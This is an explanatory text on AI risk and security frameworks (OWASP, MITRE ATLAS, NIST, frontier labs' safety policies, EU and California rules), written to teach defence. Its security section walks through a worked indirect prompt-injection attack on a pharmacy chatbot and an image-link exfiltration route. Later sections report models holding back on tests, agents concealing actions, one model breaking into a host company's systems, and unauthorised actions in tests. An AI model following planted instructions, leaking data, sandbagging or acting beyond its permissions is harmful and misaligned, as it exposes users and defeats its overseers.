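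Version 2.0 is meant to be more specific. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that it gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) adds that the new version refines the risk categories, introduces graded approaches to different levels of risk, and provides for updating the countermeasures as risks change. Such updates matter because a table of risks and measures gives no countermeasures for a risk it doesn't list.

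China's framework is not legally binding, but some of its other AI rules are. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have regulated services offered to the public, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. A Chinese company would therefore start with the binding rules and use the framework to find risks those rules don't cover.

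National standards have more force than the framework but less than the binding rules. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The GB/T in its number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. But it covers the services that the interim measures regulate, so a provider preparing for a security assessment has a practical reason to follow it. The framework still indicates which risks Chinese officials may write rules about next.

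### An overall score or a measure for each risk

Suppose staff find, a year after launch, that the benefit program wrongly refuses applicants with mental illnesses twice as often as other applicants. In Canada, they would update the assessment. The finding might add a few points for impact and for bias in the data, but unless the total crossed a boundary, the level and its duties would stay the same. The department would still have to act, because its general duties include monitoring results for unfairness, but it couldn't work out from the score what to do.

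Staff using the Chinese table would go straight to the row on bias and find a measure meant for that problem. This makes a developer more likely to fix the program, provided the measure is specific enough to follow. But the measure is voluntary, and it would be the same for a less serious case, such as a music recommender that favours one region's singers.

The Canadian method handles risks that add up better. The benefit program is hard to explain, relies on medical files, serves people who may struggle to appeal, and makes decisions that can affect them for years. Each of these might be tolerable by itself. A table of separate risks gives a measure for each, and it is easy to apply every measure and still leave refusals to a machine. The total score can trigger a duty that isn't tied to any one risk, such as having a human decide. The 15% deduction is therefore especially harmful near a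 boundary, where it can remove that duty even though the combination of risks that triggered it remains.

A department could use both methods. It could use the questionnaire's total score to determine who must approve the system and whether a human makes the decisions, and a table to choose measures for particular risks. The department would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals a year are too many, since the Canadian questionnaire has no question about that limit and the Chinese table's row on bias doesn't set one.

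## Security frameworks: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Security frameworks deal with people who deliberately try to make an AI system fail or serve their own purposes, unlike the earlier examples of the pharmacy's chatbot and the benefit program, where nobody intended the harm. The best known are two lists of ten risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks from the American nonprofit MITRE. NIST is drafting another framework, the Cyber AI Profile. All of them are voluntary.

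### Starting from an attacker

A team can start a risk assessment from the system's use, writing down its purpose, the people it affects and the ways it could hurt them, or from an attacker, writing down the attacker's goal, what the attacker can reach and the steps from there to the goal. OWASP's *Input threats*, for example, takes the second approach and defines a group of threats by an attacker who crafts inputs to a deployed system for malicious ends.

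Suppose the pharmacy chain now also lets its chatbot read customers' product reviews, look up past orders and send emails. (This example and its figures are invented.) A stranger wants to know what medicines people take, so they post a review containing an instruction to the chatbot. When a signed-in customer asks about the product, the chatbot reads the review and follows the instruction, looking up the customer's orders and emailing them to the stranger.

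Each step passes through a particular part of the system, so a developer can use the chain to find where to block it. For instance, the developer could limit the email tool to the address on the customer's account. This control is far more specific than anything in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, because it comes from working backwards from one attack.

An attacker also changes the arithmetic. When the chain estimated how many customers would take a dangerous dose, it assumed that rare failures turn up by chance, but an attacker goes looking for them. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious reviews and the stranger posts 100 versions, each with an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

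1 − 0.99^100 = 63%,

and with 300 versions it is 95%. The stranger can then reuse whichever version worked. A failure rate that would be excellent for accidents may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

### How OWASP ranks its ten risks

In 2023, OWASP first published its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. The third edition appeared in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with contributing to it.

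| 2026 rank | Risk | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that leaves by an unauthorised route | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Damaging actions by a model with too many tools, permissions or too much autonomy | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or add-ons from suppliers | 3 |
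| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering that makes a model misbehave, sometimes only after a trigger | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs, slow the service or help to copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that a person or program relies on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that the application gives the model out of the user's sight | 7 |
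| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable store from which an application fetches text for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output that other software accepts without checking | 5 |

Practitioners ranked the risks in earlier editions by vote alone. For 2026, the project also used incidents from public databases. According to Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, it collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

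The two sources disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, while misinformation would have been near the top. Voters had put misinformation near the bottom. A simple average with invented scores out of ten shows how much the weights matter. If prompt injection scores 10 in the vote and 2 for incidents, and misinformation scores 3 and 9, then

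prompt injection: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

misinformation: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5.

With equal weights, both would score 6.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" as a result. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, and the incident data can't separate the two explanations. Controlled attacks on systems in use would be a better test. Some of the project's sponsors sell AI security products and benefit when attacks rank high, although hundreds of people outside those companies also shape the list.

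Each entry in OWASP's list describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and lists mitigations, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. An appendix matches all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's Generative AI Profile, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post. A citation that uses an entry's code also needs the year, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

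### Defences against prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the manipulative text. In an indirect one, the text is in something the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the stranger's review. It can also be in an image or a recording.

Older software has a good defence against a similar attack, because a program that queries a database can mark which part of its message is a command and which is data. The database then never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the review as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Developers can train or instruct a model to ignore commands in reviews, but Radware's *OWASP Top 10 LLM*, a vendor's guide, warns that such measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

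The main defences, applied to the pharmacy, fall on either side of the moment when the model is fooled.

| Defence | In the pharmacy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep untrusted text away from the model | The chatbot stops reading reviews | Prevents attacks through reviews |
| Filter the input | A separate program screens reviews for instructions | Tries to prevent the attack |
| Constrain the model's role | Its standing instructions say to treat reviews only as information | Tries to prevent the attack |
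| Remove unneeded tools | The chatbot can't send emails | Limits the damage |
| Reduce permissions | It can look up only the signed-in customer's orders | Limits the damage |
| Check actions in ordinary code | A fixed rule allows emails only to the address on the account | Limits the damage |
| Require confirmation | The customer approves each email | Limits the damage |
| Filter the output | The chain blocks any dose missing from its table | Limits the damage |

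OWASP relies more on limiting the damage. Its 2026 list advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Apostol Vassilev, who leads a research team at NIST, similarly said in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that attacks were more numerous and powerful than the available mitigations. Models have improved a lot since then, but OWASP's advice still assumes that an attacker will eventually get through.

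The advice is sound for the email attack because a rule in ordinary code gives the same result however persuasive the review is, so rewording the review doesn't help the stranger. But the chain has to cover every route by which data can leave. Even without an email tool, a fooled model could put the customer's orders into the web address of an image, and the customer's browser would send them to the stranger's server when loading the image. OWASP covers this route under improper output handling.

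Damage limits work less well when the harm is in the answer itself. A malicious review could make the chatbot tell a parent to give a toddler the adult dose. The chatbot needs no tools to do that, and the dose filter would let the answer through because the adult dose is in the table. The chain would have to make the filter also check the patient's age, or keep reviews away from the chatbot. Keeping reviews away is cheaper, and the chatbot would be almost as useful without them.

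### The list for agents

A successful prompt injection can do more damage when the model can do more by itself. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools and often keep a memory between sessions. OWASP's LLM list covers a model as one component of an application. Many incidents involve both kinds of risk, and OWASP recommends reading the two lists together.

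*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes how hundreds of experts developed the list through a public draft and thousands of comments. Reviewers included people from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. The announcement gives examples of incidents but does not describe a weighted count like the one OWASP later used for the LLM list.

| Code | Risk | What happens | Incident named |
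|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned component while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
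| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None |
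| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account | Replit |

The list's main principle is "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Security engineers have long applied a similar rule to permissions. An agent at the pharmacy might have permission to issue refunds, for example, but still have to let an employee decide each one.

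ASI09 warns about that arrangement. An employee who approves two hundred well-argued refund requests a day may stop reading them, so requiring confirmation is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit on the refund amount.

ASI10 goes beyond security in the usual sense, because an agent can go rogue without an outside attacker. It also covers concealment by agents, which the Generative AI Profile's risk tags leave out.

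### MITRE ATLAS

An OWASP entry covers one kind of weakness, while ATLAS helps a defender follow an attack from beginning to end. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, because it believes traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths AI introduces.

ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. The entries in a column are techniques for achieving that goal. Version 5.4.0, from February 2026, has 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 narrower sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an online guide.

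Every technique and mitigation has its own code, and MITRE records which mitigations counter which techniques. Under the discovery tactic, for example, an attacker may try to find out what family of model a system uses (AML.T0014). One mitigation is to use several models together as an ensemble (AML.M0006), which makes the family harder to identify.

The links between techniques and mitigations run in both directions. The pharmacy's security staff could write out the steps of the stranger's attack, find the technique for each and collect the mitigations. They could also start from a mitigation they can afford and see what else it counters. The stranger has to complete every step, so the staff need to block only one, but defences at several steps are safer. If three independent defences each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets past them all. Two filters built on the same language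 model are not independent, though, because the wording that fools one will often fool the other.

A link between a mitigation and a technique in ATLAS shows that the mitigation is relevant, but not how often it works. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level based on the evidence for it (MITRE's *Updates*, 2025). The level "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research. A team with little time could start with techniques that have stronger evidence and leave the "feasible" ones for later.

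MITRE added 18 techniques and six mitigations to the catalogue between September 2025 and February 2026, so an assessment from the previous summer would not cover them. MITRE (2026) is also preparing software that lets defenders rehearse attacks, and its first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The pharmacy could use it to test its own defences, which it can't do with the matrix.

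### NIST's Cyber AI Profile and its priorities

NIST's profile is for organisations that already have a cybersecurity programme and want to know what AI changes. NIST and MITRE staff wrote the first version, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). They based it on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide with 106 subcategories under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

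For each subcategory, the draft covers three focus areas. "Secure" is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. "Defend" is about using AI to improve security, for instance to sort through thousands of alerts. "Thwart" is about withstanding attackers who use AI, such as criminals who send deepfakes to employees.

Each focus area has its own proposed priority. A 1 means high priority, which an organisation should usually address first. A 2 means moderate priority, and a 3 means "foundational", which is less urgent but still important. Five rows from the Govern table show how the priorities can differ.

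| Subcategory | What the organisation does | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-01 | Takes its mission into account when managing cyber risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GV.OC-03 | Understands and manages its legal duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-04 | Understands and communicates which of its services outsiders depend on | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-05 | Understands and communicates which services it depends on itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
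| GV.RM-02 | Sets and maintains its risk tolerance | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Murray and colleagues asked for this kind of ranking in the Generative AI Profile, but the profile did not include one. The pharmacy could start with the items marked 1 in the Secure column. Under GV.OC-04, it would tell customers what the chatbot is for, its known limits and what to do when it makes a mistake.

Megas and colleagues call their prioritisation subjective. They based the priority levels on expert judgement and observations in the field, and they expect organisations to adjust them. Some levels seem to mix importance with opportunity. For example, legal duties get a 1 under Defend, where the draft both suggests using AI to speed up compliance work and warns that defensive tools must handle personal data lawfully. The number doesn't show which reason counted for more.

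The ranking also applies to broad outcomes, so the pharmacy can't use it to decide whether to restrict the email tool or filter reviews first. NIST is developing more detailed guidance, called control overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI and agents. The draft profile also leaves each organisation to set its own acceptable level of risk. It gives risk tolerance a priority of 1 under Thwart because new AI-enabled attacks may call for new limits.

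### Where the NIST drafts stand

IR 8596 is still a preliminary draft. NIST released it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, its project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

An executive at the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft had no guidance for agent systems in which one AI directs another. Participants in a January workshop brought up the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). Stability is already a problem in the references, because the draft repeatedly cites OWASP's "LLM03 Supply Chain" and OWASP has used LLM03 for excessive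 agency since August.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a separate draft, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning, A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, which focuses on attacks on agents and their mitigations. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These distinctions affect the choice of defence, because a stranger who can only post reviews calls for different measures from a supplier's employee who can alter the training data. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, and is accepting comments until 18 December.

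### Harm without an attacker

OWASP's lists separate attacks from accidents less strictly than ATLAS does. The misinformation entry covers errors a model makes without an attacker, and its mitigations include grounding answers in authoritative, current sources. That advice would lead the pharmacy to its table of checked doses, a mitigation it would not find by filtering the Generative AI Profile for confabulation.

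Unfair outcomes are harder to find by this method. Nobody had attacked the emergency call program that ranked callers with strong accents too low, and ATLAS has no technique for such a case because it catalogues what adversaries do. Megas and colleagues limit the Cyber AI Profile to cybersecurity. OWASP does list biased data among the causes of misinformation, which might prompt the provider to look for wrong rankings. But a provider that only counted mistakes could still miss the gap between groups of callers.

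Security frameworks also mostly treat the organisation as the party to protect. If the stranger steals a customer's order history, that counts as sensitive information disclosure. If the pharmacy chain sells the same history to an insurer, no security control has failed, because the chain authorised the transfer. The customer would have to rely on privacy law, and may be worse off than after the theft, since an insurer can act on the information for years.

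OWASP covers fairness and privacy in a separate AI Testing Guide, which also covers harms that can occur without an attacker. A company that uses only the two top 10 lists would not run those tests.

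## Safety frameworks for the most capable models

Security frameworks mainly protect AI systems from attackers. Companies that build the most capable models also have to consider that a model might help an attacker, or do serious damage itself without anyone's permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that addresses these dangers, and EU and Californian rules now require such documents.

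The frameworks cover only extreme harm. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The pharmacy's wrong doses and the benefit program's wrongful refusals would fall far below that threshold.

### How the threshold method works

The pharmacy could estimate its risk by counting wrong answers. Developers have no such count for man-made pandemics, and they need to prevent pandemics rather than wait for data on them, so they assess what a model is able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes this approach in its section on chemical and biological weapons.

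The developer first names a severe harm, here a chemical or biological attack with catastrophic damage, and then asks what stops people from carrying it out today. One obstacle is that most people don't know how, so a model becomes dangerous when it gives them that knowledge. Anthropic sets its first capability threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

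Next, the developer tests the model, for example by comparing novices who have its help with novices who have only a search engine. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards and give it good tools to find out the most it can do. A successful attack in a test proves that the model has the ability, but a low score is still only weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

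Finally, the developer commits to stronger safeguards or a halt, depending on the result. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. It also limits who can use the model without these classifiers and pays outsiders to find ways past them. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

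With this method, a developer doesn't have to build expensive safeguards for a model too weak to need them. But "significantly help" isn't quantified, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold also describes only the model, so it doesn't show the residual risk that somebody has to accept, which is how likely the harm is once the safeguards are in place.

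### The three frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still the latest when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The OpenAI column below describes the April 2025 text, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Google DeepMind column describes version 3, from September 2025. Details in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns may be out of date and are worth checking against the current texts.

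| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with harmful goals; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades control |
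| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | High and Critical for each risk | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
| Required safeguards | A company plan for each threshold, next to recommendations for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | Protection against theft of the model, and a written argument for its safety before release |
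| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Google's internal review bodies |
| How commitments have changed | Promised in 2023 to pause if safeguards fell behind; replaced that promise in February 2026 | Reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Added manipulation and stronger measures against loss of control in 2025 |

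Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so a model that OpenAI rates Critical for its cyber abilities might not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic does act on cyber risk outside its thresholds, as it did when it delayed a model in November 2026.

At all three companies, insiders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, is told afterwards. However, the trust must approve the decision if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

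### Whether a company will halt alone

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits unconditionally only to the first.

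The gap between what Anthropic believes safety would take and what it promises to do is largest for models that automate research. For these, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search those logs for problems. The recommendation and the plan appear in the same table.

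Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a narrower exception. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

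The argument is strongest when the rivals are close behind and careless. It is weaker when a pause would lead others to pause, or when the company that wants to continue is adding most of the danger itself. If every company accepts the argument, each can point to the others and none has to stop. Anthropic has tried to limit this by promising that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. Clear evidence about a competitor's unreleased models is hard to get, so this promise may rarely apply.

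Companies sometimes pause without having promised to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model, which the company judged more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model and may extend the delay in January. This costly decision counts against the view that the frameworks are only for show, but nobody outside the company could have required it. Amodei favours a law that blocks training and deployment until matching safeguards exist, and suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

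### A threshold crossed on a forecast

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The combined gain is

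3 × 3 = 9 times a year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times in two years.

To double the pace, developers would need the 81-fold gain within one year. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough, because research also depends on computing power and experiments that take time.

Even with this definition, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR reviewed Anthropic's private evidence on models from July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it had just judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. According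 to the securities filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take months to build. In this case, crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a halt. The main new obligation is outside review of any report on such models from which Anthropic has removed important information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also records that the company had changed this threshold and the one for novel weapons since its previous report. Early definitions do need correcting, but a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it has a temptation to choose a definition that suits its test results.

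### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act sets separate, binding duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers these models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

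Under the chapter, a provider writes a safety framework, sends it to the European Commission's AI Office and reports on each model. The provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines **risk tiers**, measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the provider decides in advance what would count as a higher level of risk.

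The provider also writes **acceptance criteria**, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then adds a **safety margin** for errors in its tests, improvements after release and safeguards that fail. In a hypothetical example, a provider places a model in its top cyber tier if the model can complete 60% of a set of difficult attacks. Better tools and prompts have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points in the months after testing, so the provider applies the top tier's safeguards from 45%. A model that scores 50% would count as top-tier, although it hasn't yet reached 60%.

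A signatory commits to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. This commitment is closer to Anthropic's 2023 promise than to its current policy. But the provider chooses the tiers, the criteria and the margin, much as a provider of a high-risk system does under Article 9. The AI Office can challenge these choices, and the maximum fine is the same as for providers of high-risk systems. A weak criterion may therefore cost a provider more than it would under a voluntary framework, but only if the Office can recognise that it is weak.

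### What California's SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose mitigations, use outside assessors and protect model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use.

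SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties. The law doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident.

Its most useful provision requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation of these rules can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but a court case over a broken safety promise would embarrass them and probably expose internal documents.

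The companies have, however, written separate documents to meet legal requirements. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company might therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law, unless its compliance document contains the same promise.

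A compliance document can also be fairly routine. METR (2025) released a free template that companies can adapt, based mainly on the EU chapter with additions from SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, as Critical for cybersecurity. It first gave that rating to the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and explained the decision most fully for that earlier model.

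OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with benchmarks and expert assessments. The model scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In the experts' tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

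OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The second requirement was necessary because, as the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. When a model came close to Critical, OpenAI had to write the standard and meet it within a few weeks.

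| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | It announces changes to its safety practices and a rewrite of the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |

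OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made the first announcement 27 days before the release described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI stopped some work during this period. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to the halt described in the framework depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI also judged for itself.

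The safeguards cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. In a set of attempts to trick the model, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, somebody who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI needs the other safeguards too. That person would still face the classifiers and might lose their account.

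OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious actions, because a model that behaves well in tests may not do so in every real task.

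### What the British tests showed

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published an outside check of the models' cyber abilities on 1 December 2026. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had planted a way in, so a model would have to find its own to succeed.

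The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty. Even at 78%, an attacker who made two independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

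The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating of both models. The result is strong evidence for the second condition, on new attacks against protected targets, but the test was easier than a real attack because a setup error gave the models some access they shouldn't have had and no security team was watching the network. Another outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, suggests that the missing defenders matter. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. The testers may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened".

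Given the doubt, OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating, because underrating the model would be more dangerous than overrating it. Defenders also have reason to act on the rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

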